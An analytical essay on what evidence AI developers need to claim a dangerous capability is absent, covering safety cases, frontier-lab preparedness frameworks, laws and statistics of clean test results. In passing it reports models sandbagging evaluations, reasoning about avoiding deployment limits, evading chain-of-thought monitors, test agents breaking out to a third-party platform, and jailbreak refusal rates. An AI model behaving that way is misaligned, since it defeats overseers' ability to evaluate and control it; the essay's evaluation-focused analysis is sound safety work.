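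**Delaying a model's release also delays its benefits.** A model kept in a laboratory for six months is not being used to find bugs or help with medical research. Bengio accepts that slowing down could mean giving up large benefits, but says that deciding rationally means weighing them against the risks. He thinks it would be better to find the cure for cancer a little later if faster progress would double our life expectancy but risk killing everyone.

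His example is easy because the harm is so extreme. For lesser hazards, delay may well do more harm than the hazard, and the break-even calculation allows for that. Suppose a tool that helps hospitals repair their software has an expected loss of $8 million if the hazard is present, and waiting would cost $10 million. Releasing it then makes sense even if the hazard is certain, so the developer doesn't need an absence claim, though the people who bear the loss may not be the ones who gain. The developer will often estimate the cost of delay, so a reviewer should check that figure as carefully as the test results.

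Homeland Security News Wire's *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence* (September 2026) argues that extraordinary dangers deserve serious investigation, but that people who allege them should provide extraordinary evidence. It warns that once human extinction is on one side of a calculation, almost any sacrifice on the other seems acceptable, although the severity of an outcome is a poor guide to its probability. One of its examples is a warning by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that a swarm of AI agents could take over much of the internet within six to twelve months. Most people cannot assess frontier AI for themselves and have to trust those who build it, so the article argues that experts have a special responsibility when they talk about catastrophe.

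The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen takes a harder line in the reconstruction by Koçak and colleagues, arguing that the case for existential risk from AI offers no testable hypotheses. He also finds it contradictory, since it involves a system capable enough to destroy the world yet so limited that a bug or a blindly followed rule could derail it. He holds that extraordinary claims require extraordinary proof and concludes that these are unfounded speculation. The language models paired his argument with that of Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent pessimist, who describes how a system might deceive its operators, exploit security flaws and escape. Koçak and colleagues comment that this apparent dispute about the future is partly about what kind of claim counts as evidence.

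The more severe a hazard is, the lower the probability of it we should be willing to accept, even though, as the article says, severity does not make it more probable. In the example, the break-even point fell from 50% to 0.05%. The article is right that this can go too far. If the loss is large enough, the break-even probability falls below anything that evidence could establish, and nothing would be allowed under the calculation. To avoid this, we have to ask how much support the hazard had in the first place.

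Whether a claim is extraordinary depends on that support too. Andreessen never stated the premise that AI destroying humanity is an extraordinary claim. The language models added it to his argument, and his opponents would reject it. What counts as extraordinary also changes over time. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, and *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component* cites the incident as an example of stealth and situational awareness. After that incident, the claim that an agent might get out of its test environment is hard to call extraordinary, though a claim about extinction may still be.

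Lawyers distinguish the burden of producing some evidence from the burden of persuading the court, and the two can fall on different parties. A similar division would work for safety cases. Whoever alleges a hazard would give enough support to add it to the list of hazards the case must address, and the developer would then have to persuade the reviewer that it is absent. If critics had to prove a hazard, they would need the developer's model and data.

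### Igniting the atmosphere

The article in Homeland Security News Wire uses the Manhattan Project as its model. In 1942, physicists working on what became the project asked whether an atomic explosion could get hot enough to set off a self-sustaining nuclear reaction in the air. Hans Bethe, Emil Konopinski and others calculated that it could not, and the first atomic test went ahead in 1945.

Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller set out the reasoning in a 1946 report, *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs*. For a fire of this kind to spread, reactions between nitrogen nuclei must release energy faster than the heated air radiates it away. The three physicists compared the two rates over a range of temperatures. The losses exceeded the gains even under assumptions about the nitrogen that they chose to favour ignition and called rather extravagant. The margin was narrowest at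 a temperature far beyond what the bombs of the time could produce, where losses were about 1.6 times gains. They then described a further effect that would make a chain reaction impossible even at that temperature.

The physicists gave a positive reason to believe that the hazard was absent. They identified a condition that the hazard required and argued from physics that it would not hold, even in situations nobody had tested. This went beyond observing that no explosion had ever ignited the air. They still called further work highly desirable, because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental foundation.

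The article uses the episode to argue that people who warn about AI should provide more evidence. But the physicists did not wait for proof that the air would burn. They could not yet rule it out, so they investigated, in the article's words, "until the evidence could bear the weight of the decision". Those who wanted to run the test showed that it was safe, which is what the strong standard requires of an AI developer.

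The physicists in 1942 could apply well-understood laws of energy loss, but nobody has a comparable theory of what a trained AI model will do. As Bengio notes, engineers design how a system learns but do not directly design its behaviour. Most claims that a hazard is absent from an AI system therefore have to rest on tests, and developers have to make conservative assumptions about some of what the physicists could calculate from theory.

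### The Nimrod

On 2 September 2006, a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, and all fourteen people on board died. BAE Systems and the Royal Air Force's project team had drawn up a safety case for the aircraft between 2001 and 2005, with QinetiQ as independent adviser.

Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the inquiry, condemned that safety case in *The Nimrod Review* (2009). He found that many people had assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for thirty years, and he concluded that this assumption had turned the safety case into a paperwork exercise. BAE Systems had left about 40% of the hazards marked as open and 30% unclassified. In his view, a careful safety case would have found the danger of fire and prevented the loss of the aircraft.

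Thirty years of flying is strong evidence against any defect that would bring down an aircraft within a few flights, but much weaker evidence against a leak that causes a fire only when fuel reaches a hot pipe in the wrong place. The review also traced the danger partly to modifications made after the Nimrod entered service, so flights before those modifications were not evidence about the aircraft flying in 2006.

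The people who wrote the safety case were supposed to show that the aircraft was safe, but they assumed it was. They could therefore treat an open hazard as unfinished paperwork, when nobody had yet supported the claim that the aircraft was safe from it. In practice they were applying something like the weak standard. An AI developer whose model has been in use for a year without a known incident could easily do the same, especially if it has changed the model's tools or given it more freedom in that time. To rely on that record, the developer would have to show that a year of use would have revealed the hazard and that the system is still the same in the relevant ways.

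### Different standards for different decisions

The strong standard suits decisions that expose people to a hazard, but not all decisions do. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component*, which reported its trial in August 2026, gives an example. RobotCorp is a fictional company whose robots work alongside people in car factories and laboratories. Its chief executive wants to use a coding agent based on Google's Gemini 2.5 to write the robots' software.

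The safety team first considered using the model throughout the company. When it could not answer the objections to DeepMind's scheming case, it limited the plan to a coding agent for product development. It then added controls, such as physical robot limits that no software can override and a block on code that does not match an approved request. Finally, it changed the decision, so that the chief executive would decide at a gate review, a checkpoint between project stages, whether to pay for more work on the controls and the evidence.

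The main claim in RobotCorp's safety case is that the deployed agent has a less than 1 in 10,000 chance of causing unacceptable harm over three months. Unacceptable harm means any death, more than one casualty or a loss of more than $10 million. For now, the team argues only that somebody could make the case for this claim once the company has built the controls and gathered the evidence. This is close to the weak standard, since nothing has so far ruled out making the agent safe.

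Whether that is enough for a gate review also depends on what the extra work costs and what it could gain. Suppose the work would cost $2 million, and an agent that passed the final safety review would be worth $50 million to the company. The work is then worth funding if the chance of success is above $2 million / $50 million, or 4%. The chief executive therefore has enough reason to continue even if the safety team can show only that success is at least 5% likely. The same 5% would be far too low to justify letting the agent write code for a robot that works next to people.

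These figures are invented, and the team acknowledges that it did not compare costs and benefits for the real trial. The figures also depend on nobody facing the hazard during the extra work and on the later decision to deploy being a genuine one. A company that has already spent $2 million may be tempted to treat the final review as a formality, which is what the Nimrod's safety case became.

Even under the weak standard, a reviewer at the gate can check for problems that the next stage cannot solve. These matter much more than missing test results, which the next stage is meant to produce. For example, the RobotCorp team listed eighteen defeaters to its case, one of which was that long use of the agent might change how employees behave in ways that nobody can foresee. The team rated this defeater as highly serious and noted that more evidence or better arguments would not solve it, so it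 should worry the chief executive more than all the missing evidence.

### A procedure for choosing the standard

The people who will rely on a claim that a hazard is absent can choose its standard in five steps, preferably before anyone has seen the test results. If a law or the developer's own policy already sets a threshold, they should use whichever is stricter.

1. *Severity.* Estimate the loss if the hazard leads to harm, including deaths and injuries and the losses of people outside the company. The estimate should explain the target in the main claim. RobotCorp's team listed the lack of any derivation for its 1 in 10,000 as a defeater to its own case. At that probability, a loss of $10 million comes to an average of only $1,000, so the justification, if there is one, probably lies in the deaths and injuries.

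2. *Reversibility.* Ask how much of the harm the developer could stop or undo after noticing it. A company can switch off a model that runs on its own servers, but it cannot recall weights that it has published. RobotCorp planned to suspend its agent and quarantine the agent's code after an alarm, but harmful code could sit in the product between its approval and the alarm. Experts may disagree sharply at this step. Koçak and colleagues found that one root of the disagreement between Yampolskiy and the AI researcher Yann LeCun was whether good AI systems could counter rogue ones and so make failures recoverable. When such a dispute is unresolved, it is safer to assume that the harm is permanent.

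3. *Cost of delay.* Estimate what it would cost to wait for better evidence, which is usually much less than the cost of never releasing the system. Together with the first two estimates, this gives the break-even probability.

4. *Prior support for the hazard.* Estimate how likely the hazard was before the tests, using known mechanisms, results from similar systems and past incidents. A convenient base rate can decide the answer by itself. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of a hundred major inventions, none of which killed humanity, set against about a dozen human ancestors, each of which a more intelligent successor species replaced. Anyone who relies on one comparison should explain why it fits better than the others.

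5. *The standard.* Compare the prior probability with the break-even probability and choose from the table.

| Situation | What to require |
|---|---|
| Nobody faces the hazard until a later decision | The weak standard, at a level that makes the next stage worth its cost |
| People will face the hazard, and its prior probability is already below break-even | The strong standard, which the developer may meet with background evidence if the case sets that evidence out |
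| People will face the hazard, and its prior probability is above break-even | The strong standard, with enough new evidence to bring the hazard below break-even |
| People will face the hazard, and no available evidence could bring it below break-even | A different decision |

Prior support makes a large difference to the third row. With a break-even probability of 5% and tests that never raise a false alarm, a hazard with a prior probability of 50% requires a detection power of about 95% for a clean result to bring it down to 5%. If the prior probability is 10%, a detection power of about 53% is enough. A critic can therefore raise the amount of testing the developer has to do by providing good evidence for a hazard, but not by merely describing it.

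In the last row, the developer can narrow the use, add controls or run a smaller, reversible trial, then repeat the steps for the new decision. RobotCorp's team did this twice, when it limited the agent to product development and when it replaced the decision to deploy with a decision to fund more work.

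## What developers' policies and laws require

Several AI developers have policies that name dangerous levels of capability and list the safeguards a model needs once it reaches one. Such a policy can require the safeguards only when there is positive reason to believe a model has the capability, or as soon as nobody can rule it out. It must also specify what justifies concluding that a model has not reached the level. OpenAI's decisions since July 2025 follow a fairly clear rule for when safeguards are required, but a much less clear one for ruling the capability out.

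OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which dates from December 2023, sets two levels, High and Critical, for biological and chemical weapons, cyber-attacks and AI self-improvement.

### High without definitive evidence

OpenAI rates a model as High in biology if it could meaningfully help a novice to create severe biological harm. In July 2025 it released ChatGPT agent, which could search the web, run code and work through long tasks by itself. In the *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), which reports the model's tests and safeguards, OpenAI wrote that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could give a novice such help, but would treat it as High as a precaution. OpenAI therefore based the rating on not having ruled out the hazard.

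The evidence was mixed. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, gave ChatGPT agent ten questions that require a thorough literature search and that OpenAI's earlier model o3 usually got wrong. ChatGPT agent answered four correctly, compared with an average of 1.5 for o3. Seven experts invited by OpenAI thought the model could compress days of research into minutes. They also found that it gave wrong details that could set a semi-experienced person back by months, and that a beginner would still need laboratory skills. On a set of virology questions, it did no better than earlier models.

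OpenAI relied mainly on the trend. Its previous models had already been on the cusp of High, and although each improvement looked minor, several together could carry a model over the threshold. Considering the trend matters because a developer that only asks whether each model is much more dangerous than the last can answer "no" every time and still end up with a very dangerous model.

Fortune (2025) reported that the safeguards included refusing prompts that might be meant to help someone make a bioweapon and flagging suspicious requests for expert review. In *Risky Business*, the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a security non-profit, recommended the precautionary rating to other developers as good practice. OpenAI then used almost the same words to rate the reasoning version of GPT-5.

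### Three tests that a dangerous model would pass

In November 2025, OpenAI found that its coding model GPT-5.1-Codex-Max did not reach a High rating in cybersecurity, but expected its models to do so soon. Three months later, it rated GPT-5.3-Codex High.

OpenAI rates a model High in cybersecurity if it removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. For the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), OpenAI analysed past incidents in which such attacks caused severe harm. Each had required the attackers to find advanced, exploitable flaws, carry out an attack from start to finish, and work consistently enough to scale up or avoid discovery. OpenAI matched each skill with a test and set a "canary threshold" for it.

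If every High model would pass all three tests, a model that fails one is not High, so a failure is a positive reason to believe that the hazard is absent. Passing all three removes that reason but does not show that the model is High, because the tests leave out a good deal, such as defenders who notice an attack and respond. GPT-5.2-Codex had fallen short on consistency. GPT-5.3-Codex passed all three tests, so OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that the model was High.

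"Cannot rule out" is a stronger claim here than that the hazard was possible, because three attempts to exclude it had failed, but a weaker claim than that the hazard was present. GPT-5.3-Codex solved none of the multi-stage attack scenarios that the security company Irregular gave it, which is some evidence that it still lacked the capability. OpenAI applied the safeguards anyway. It trained the model to refuse harmful requests, monitored conversations, tracked risky behaviour by account, and required people who often used the riskiest functions to verify their identity.

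The earlier finding that GPT-5.2-Codex was not High looks less secure in hindsight. The model scored 87% on OpenAI's consistency test, and its successor scored 90%. OpenAI ran 34 challenges three times each, so the gap is about three attempts out of 102. The two models tied on the test of finding flaws and differed clearly only on simulated networks, where the successor completed 12 of 15 scenarios and GPT-5.2-Codex completed 8. If the consistency score alone kept GPT-5.2-Codex below High, about three more successful attempts could have changed the finding from "not High" to "cannot rule out High".

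OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described GPT-5.3-Codex as "our first model that hits 'high'". Fortune (2026) reported both this remark and the company's statement that it lacked definitive evidence. Someone who read only Altman's post would think OpenAI had found the capability, so a safety case that cites such a rating should quote the system card.

### From "cannot rule out" to "meets"

A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help. It is also Critical if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal.

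OpenAI changed its assessment of the model Astra over 25 days in 2026. It announced the steps in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* and *Path to Astra* (all 2026).

| Date | OpenAI's wording on Critical | Evidence | Safeguards announced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 August | "cannot rule out" | Preliminary tests and expert assessments | Isolated test environments, stronger protection of the weights, monitoring of all agentic use, a pause for internal work on Astra that did not meet the new rules |
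| 18 August | "may meet" | The same, described as preliminary evidence | A two-week pause in some training of models meant for release, with the largest planned run still on hold |
| 1 September | "meets" | A new test built from recent flaws, and expert-led attacks on a browser and an operating system | Stronger refusals, monitoring that can stop unauthorised actions by the released model, advanced cyber functions for a small group of testers first |

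On 7 August OpenAI had not ruled out the hazard, and by 1 September it believed the hazard was present. If the company had waited for the stronger finding before acting, Astra would have spent those 25 days under weaker controls, and a model that can break into well-defended systems may be dangerous inside the company as well as outside it.

OpenAI used a different rule for restarting the largest training run. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* quotes the company's statement that the run would wait while it established "more evidence of alignment", meaning evidence that the model behaves as intended. This rule requires a positive reason to go ahead. But when OpenAI restarted the run on 28 August, it said it did so because new safety and security requirements were in place. Better controls can justify a restart, but they are not evidence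 about the model's tendencies.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), released with the model on 3 September, gives more of the evidence. Astra scored 100% on a public test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, but OpenAI suspected that some of the flaws were in Astra's training data. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then recalled a different published flaw and exploited that instead. OpenAI therefore built a test from flaws disclosed after Astra's knowledge cutoff. Astra did far better on this test than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and exploited two previously unknown flaws.

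OpenAI's experts also gave Astra a browser to attack, with no guidance on how. Astra succeeded after 29 hours. The experts then noticed that this build lacked some of the protections in the public release, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack to that release, which took another 12 hours.

Irregular, which tested Astra separately, saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. The definition of Critical refers to "many hardened" systems, so a sceptic could still dispute the rating. But a false alarm was a less serious mistake than a missed hazard, so OpenAI could reasonably act before settling that dispute.

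### Findings that a threshold was not crossed

Findings that a model is below a threshold need better support than precautionary ratings do, and OpenAI's support for them varies.

For GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI wrote that it could "rule out High" in AI self-improvement, a level equivalent to a capable mid-career research engineer. It based this conclusion on two tests. In one, the model had to reproduce changes to a large internal code base, and it did about as well as its predecessors. In the other, it had to diagnose 20 problems that had each held up a major OpenAI project for at least a day, and it did slightly worse than GPT-5.2-Codex. These results are positive reasons to believe that the capability was absent, but ruling it out requires stronger evidence, and OpenAI did not say how low the probability of the capability had to be.

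There are two reasons to doubt this conclusion. In the same card, Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, reported that GPT-5.3-Codex sometimes sandbagged on questions about its capabilities and in some cases reasoned about avoiding limits on its deployment. Seven months later, OpenAI disclosed in the Astra card that some of the problems in the diagnosis test had turned out to be unsolvable under test conditions, so failing them was not evidence of inability. The conclusion may well have been right, but the evidence was weaker than "rule out" suggests.

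Astra's biology ratings include both kinds of finding. For the High rating, OpenAI used four tests of laboratory knowledge and counted every refusal as a correct answer, because a model that declines to answer may still know the answer. On one test, this raised Astra's score from 63% to 90%, over the 80% threshold. Astra exceeded three of the four thresholds under this rule, and would have exceeded only two without it. Heather Douglas described the same choice in her example of doubtful liver slides. OpenAI resolved the doubt in favour of finding the hazard and rated Astra High as a precaution.

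A model is rated Critical only if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat or can complete the full engineering cycle without human help. OpenAI used four other tests, including one on a version of Astra without trained refusals.

| What the model had to predict | Threshold | Astra's best result |
|---|---|---|
| How well altered virus shells package | 0.600 | 0.528 |
| How single changes affect a human protein | 0.60 | 0.40 |
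| How well bat coronaviruses enter cells | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| Which mutations arise as bacterial viruses evolve (lower is better) | 9.40 | 12.58 |

Astra crossed none of these thresholds, so OpenAI concluded that it "does not need to be treated as Critical". That wording is more modest than "rule out", and the conclusion rests on a proxy-task argument. In the protein test, for example, the model receives about half of the measurements and predicts the rest, which should be easier than designing something new.

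The argument has gaps, some of which OpenAI points out. It says the thresholds for the three newer tests are difficult to set, bases them partly on a survey of 14 outside experts, and expects to change them. All four tests concern biological prediction and design, but OpenAI's list of bottlenecks at the Critical level also includes laboratory assistance, operational assistance and automation. A low score on predicting mutations is little evidence about whether a model could run the engineering cycle unaided. SecureBio also recorded its highest scores yet on a virology test, and versions of Astra were the first models it had tested to produce usable protein designs within the task's limits. OpenAI thus gives some positive reason to believe that Astra can't design new threats, but much less reason to believe that it can't run the engineering cycle unaided, which is the other route to Critical.

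OpenAI's uncertainty about whether its models reach High capability in biology has lasted far longer than its uncertainty about Critical capability in cybersecurity. It was still using precautionary language about biology more than thirteen months after the release of ChatGPT agent, and it says that studies in real laboratories may still change its conclusion. A precautionary rating lets a developer release a model without settling the question, so someone has to make sure the studies happen.

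OpenAI has become more explicit about what it means when tests of a model's tendencies find no failures. In July 2026, *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* reported that internal use of a long-running model had revealed failures that OpenAI's pre-release tests missed. On 9 September, OpenAI added a warning to the Astra card that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". A developer that copies only the clean test results into a safety case would leave out that warning.

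### What a precautionary rating leaves to prove

Once a developer treats a dangerous capability as present, it needs a control argument instead of an inability argument, and its claims that hazards are absent become claims that the safeguards won't fail. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Before Astra's launch, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation based on an internal report about the safeguards, and the company's leaders then decided that the safeguards were sufficient.

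Part of the evidence came from jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's refusals. On one set seeking forbidden cyber help, OpenAI found that Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each new attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker would have about an 83% chance of succeeding at least once in twenty attempts. Real attempts are not independent, but the safety case clearly can't rest on refusals alone. OpenAI also uses classifiers, account restrictions and human investigators.

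OpenAI's monitoring of Astra's chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers or acts, has also become a weaker safeguard. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra controls this text better than its predecessor did and is less likely to put incriminating information in it. When testers pushed Astra to evade the monitors, it could sandbag (deliberately underperform) without detection. OpenAI found Astra better behaved overall, and these results come mostly from tests in which people told the model to evade. They still count against any claim that the monitors would catch a model that tried to evade them.

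Outsiders can check only part of this, because OpenAI publishes a summary of the safeguards report and withholds details that might help attackers. *ChatGPT Agent: evals and safeguards*, a critical post about the 2025 release, argues that the standard for the security controls required by a High rating is so vague that nobody outside the company could disprove a claim to have met it. An independent reviewer with access to the full report would help, but only if the standard is specific enough for a system to fail it.

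### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

In May 2025, two months before OpenAI made a similar decision, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a set of safeguards against theft of the model's weights and against its misuse for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not established that the model crossed the threshold for ASL-3. It applied the safeguards as a precaution because it could no longer clearly rule this out, as it had done for earlier models.

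The 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy put the burden of proof on the company. To keep a model under lighter safeguards, Anthropic had to show that the model was unlikely to reach the threshold. This involved mapping the likely routes to harm, running tests that gave strong evidence that the model lacked the necessary skills, and trying hard to elicit those skills. The policy therefore applied the strong standard, and required extra safeguards by default if the company couldn't meet it. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, so a safety case should not cite the 2025 wording as current.

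Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework defines critical capability levels, at which a model could pose a severe risk without further protection. The company runs early-warning tests, each with an alert threshold that a model should reach before it reaches the critical level. An alert leads to a response plan, and bodies such as the company's AGI Safety Council review the plan. In 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert threshold for one critical level in cybersecurity, but Google found that it had not reached the level itself.

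An alert is a positive reason to believe that the hazard is near. A result below the alert threshold is stronger evidence that the hazard is absent when the threshold is further below the dangerous level. Suppose the dangerous level corresponds to 80 points on a test and the alert to 60. If testers might underestimate a model by 10 points, and it could gain 15 more before the next test, a model that scores 59 might reach 84 without setting off an alert. A safety case that relies on an alert threshold should therefore estimate both how far testers might underestimate the model and how much it could gain between tests.

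### Laws

California considered a stricter standard than any of these policies. Under the first version of SB 1047, a bill that State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024, a developer could avoid most of its duties by making a "positive safety determination". To do so, it had to be able to reasonably exclude the possibility that its model had a hazardous capability or came close to one, with a margin for safety and for later modifications. Despite the name, a positive reason to believe the model was safe would not have been enough. Legislators renamed the determination a "limited duty exemption" and later dropped it. The final bill required developers to take reasonable care, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

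California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, in force since January 2026, mainly requires disclosure. Large developers must publish how they set and assess thresholds for catastrophic capabilities, and summarise their assessments when they release a new frontier model. The Act lets them choose both the thresholds and the standard of evidence, so its requirements do not depend on any of the four statements. But it forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so a developer that writes "we ruled this out" when it only failed to find the hazard could be taking a legal risk.

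The European Union's Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI is voluntary, and developers can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories whose models may pose systemic risks must justify why those risks are acceptable, describe their safety margins, and state the conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. This is close to what Buhl and colleagues ask of a safety case. It amounts to a strong standard for the system as a whole, although the Code does not set a probability that the justification must reach.

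OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) explains how the company's practices align with the California Act and the Code. Its assessments apply to released models and only in some cases to internal ones, where the risk is that a model evades oversight. In August 2026 Astra was still unreleased, and OpenAI justified its new controls under the Preparedness Framework, which it says goes beyond current legal requirements. A reviewer who checked only what these laws require could miss the rules that mattered most while the model was in development.

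## Showing that a dangerous capability is absent

To make an inability argument, which claims that a model lacks a dangerous capability, a developer usually starts from tests the model failed. The developer names the harm and identifies the tasks a system would have to complete to cause it. It then elicits the model's best performance on those tasks, compares the result with a threshold, and argues that a model that scores below the threshold would also be unable to complete the tasks in the real world. The last step is the hardest, because a flawed test can give a capable model a low score.

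### The cyber inability template

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) works through these steps for cyber-attacks. A developer could fill in the template to argue that a model would pose no unacceptable cyber risk even without safeguards.

The argument begins with a set of "risk models" for the harm, each of which combines an attacker, a method and a target. In the main example, the AI system helps a technical non-expert find and exploit flaws in critical national infrastructure as effectively as a cybersecurity apprentice could. The developer tests at least the easiest risk models, assuming that a system that can't help with a simple attack is unlikely to help with a difficult one. This assumption is safer for people than for AI models, which sometimes fail at easy tasks and succeed at hard ones. A developer who relies on it should therefore test a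 few of the harder risk models too.

The next step is to choose proxy tasks. Goemans and colleagues use capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver breaks into a prepared system and finds a hidden string of characters. One set tests whether the model can discover flaws, and another whether it can exploit them. The attack requires both skills, so a model that falls short on either set should be unable to provide the help described in the risk model. The developer has to support this inference with expert opinion or experiments showing that the challenges resemble the real work.

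Testers then try to get the best performance they can from the model by improving the prompts, giving it tools such as a web browser, building scaffolding around it and fine-tuning it on similar tasks. For the most demanding risk models, Goemans and colleagues want them to continue until the model no longer fails for trivial reasons and further effort brings little improvement. Less effort may be enough if the attacker in the risk model is a novice. The developer may also need several kinds of test, because an attacker with some technical skill could do better by building an agent than by chatting with the model.

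The threshold is based on how well people do without the model. Suppose that, using only internet search, non-experts solve 10% of the challenges and apprentices solve 40%. If non-experts who also have the model solve 15%, it has helped them but hasn't brought them up to the apprentices' level. The developer should still set the threshold well below 40%, because some apprentices who score below the average could also do damage, and outsiders may later get more out of the model than the testers did.

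Proxy tasks don't work for new kinds of attack, because nobody can write one for an attack that nobody has thought of. Goemans and colleagues instead rely on the developer to monitor for new attacks, revise the safety case and take the system offline if necessary. That part of the case depends on the developer's ability to respond rather than on the model's inability. It may be the weaker part, since a claim of this kind came out at only about 20% in an illustrative calculation by Barrett and colleagues.

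Goemans and colleagues published the template in November 2024, when developers relied largely on inability arguments. Frontier models such as GPT-5.3-Codex and Astra have since passed many tests of this kind, so developers can no longer argue that these models are unable to carry out cyber-attacks. The template's structure still suits weaker models and harms that the strongest models cannot yet cause.

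### When a clean result is evidence

A clean result, in which a test finds no sign of the hazard, is evidence of absence only if it is more probable when the hazard is absent than when it is present. The geologist Dugald Bell was among the first people to use the phrase "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence", but he argued from missing evidence himself in 1897. Some geologists thought that the sea had once covered much of Britain and that drifting ice had carried boulders across it. Bell replied that the sea would have left traces all over the country, and hardly any had been found.

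Bell's argument was reasonable because a sea is hard to miss. The philosopher Elliott Sober set out the probabilities behind such arguments in 2009. Finding nothing is strong evidence that something is absent if the search would very probably have found it had it been there. If the search would probably have missed it, finding nothing is still evidence, but usually weak enough to ignore.

For a safety case, this comes down to the test's detection power, d. Let q be the probability of the hazard before the test. If the test never raises a false alarm, the probability of the hazard after a clean result is

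q(1 − d) / [q(1 − d) + (1 − q)]

Suppose that 1,000 models are alike as far as anyone can tell, and that 200 of them have a dangerous capability. A test with a detection power of 0.9 catches 180 of these and misses 20. The 800 harmless models also pass. Of the 820 models with a clean result, 20 are dangerous, or about 2.4%. Other values of detection power give very different answers from the same starting point:

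| Detection power | Probability of the hazard after a clean result |
|---|---|
| 0 | 20% |
| 0.5 | 11% |
| 0.9 | 2.4% |
| 0.99 | 0.25% |

Every row except the first gives some positive reason to believe the hazard is absent. But if the threshold for ruling it out is 5%, as in the earlier example of the coding assistant, only the last two rows qualify. To meet that threshold, the developer would need a detection power of at least 79%.

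False alarms make less difference here. If the test wrongly flagged a tenth of the harmless models, 720 of them would pass instead of 800, and the probability of the hazard after a clean result would rise from 2.4% to 2.7%. A clean result would provide no evidence only if the test flagged harmless models as often as dangerous ones.

Several weak tests can add up to a strong one if they are independent. Seven independent tests, each with a detection power of 0.5, would together miss a hazard less than 1% of the time. But tests of the same model are rarely independent. If all seven use the same poor scaffolding, a capable model may fail all of them for that reason, and the developer would learn little more than from a single test.

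A safety case should therefore estimate detection power and explain where the estimate comes from. One method is to give the test to people or models known to have the capability. If 18 of 20 skilled attackers score above the threshold, the best estimate is 90%, but with so few attackers the true figure could be as low as 68%. Detection power may also be lower for an AI system, which could have the skill and still fail for reasons that don't affect people, such as losing track of a long task. Without such an estimate, a reviewer can't tell which row of the table the case belongs in.

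### The rule of three

Detection power also depends on how many times the testers try. If a model can complete an attack in 1% of attempts, ten attempts have only about a 10% chance of revealing the capability, while 300 attempts have a 95% chance.

The rule of three generalises this. If an event does not occur in n independent trials, the upper 95% confidence bound on its rate is about 3/n. If the rate is p, the probability of n trials without the event is (1 − p)^n, which falls to 5% when p is roughly 3/n and is lower still at higher rates. *Missing data as data* credits the rule to Hanley and Lippman-Hand, and medical researchers use it for side effects that they haven't seen in a trial.

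| Clean trials | Upper 95% bound on the rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | 1 in 10 |
| 300 | 1 in 100 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |

Most realistic tests cannot establish a bound of one in a million. If each trial took an hour and the developer ran a hundred at a time, the three million trials needed would take more than three years. A single success in 300 trials would raise the upper bound from 1% to about 1.6% and show that the capability exists.

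The more attempts an attacker can make, the lower the bound needs to be. At a 1% success rate, someone who makes a hundred independent attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. To keep the chance of any success in a thousand attempts below 5%, the rate would have to be below about 1 in 20,000, and testers would need nearly 60,000 trials without a success to show that.

The trials must also be independent and resemble the conditions in the claim. Suppose testers run ten tasks thirty times each, and the model fails every time. If the outcome depends mostly on the task, the effective number of trials is closer to ten than to 300, and the upper bound on its success rate is about 26% rather than 1%. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly researchers looked for harm, as well as how many patients they studied and for how long. A trial in which the model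 lacked the tools that an attacker would use does not count toward n.

### Why "no significant difference" is not enough

Some tests measure a capability by its effect on people. Researchers give one group access to the model, withhold it from another and compare the results. They then usually check whether the difference is statistically significant, which by convention means that a difference at least as large would occur less than 5% of the time if the model had no effect.

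If the difference between two treatments in a trial is not significant, it could be due to chance or to a real effect that the trial was too small to detect. Altman and Bland (1995), in *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*, give the example of a trial comparing two treatments for bleeding veins. The researchers had calculated that they needed 1,800 patients but studied 100, which gave them only a 5% chance of a significant result even if one treatment was better by the amount they considered worthwhile. They concluded that the treatments were equally effective, although their results were compatible with a difference in cure rates of up to 20 percentage points.

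This mistake can last for years. Altman and Bland describe 24 trials of clot-dissolving drugs given after a heart attack. Only five found a significant effect, but when researchers combined the trials, they found that the drugs reduced deaths by 22%.

In a safety case, the usual significance test also creates a bad incentive, because a developer that needed only "no significant difference" could get it by running a small trial. *Using Noninferiority Tests to Evaluate Telemedicine and E-Health Services* points out that having fewer participants makes a non-significant result more likely without making the groups any more alike.

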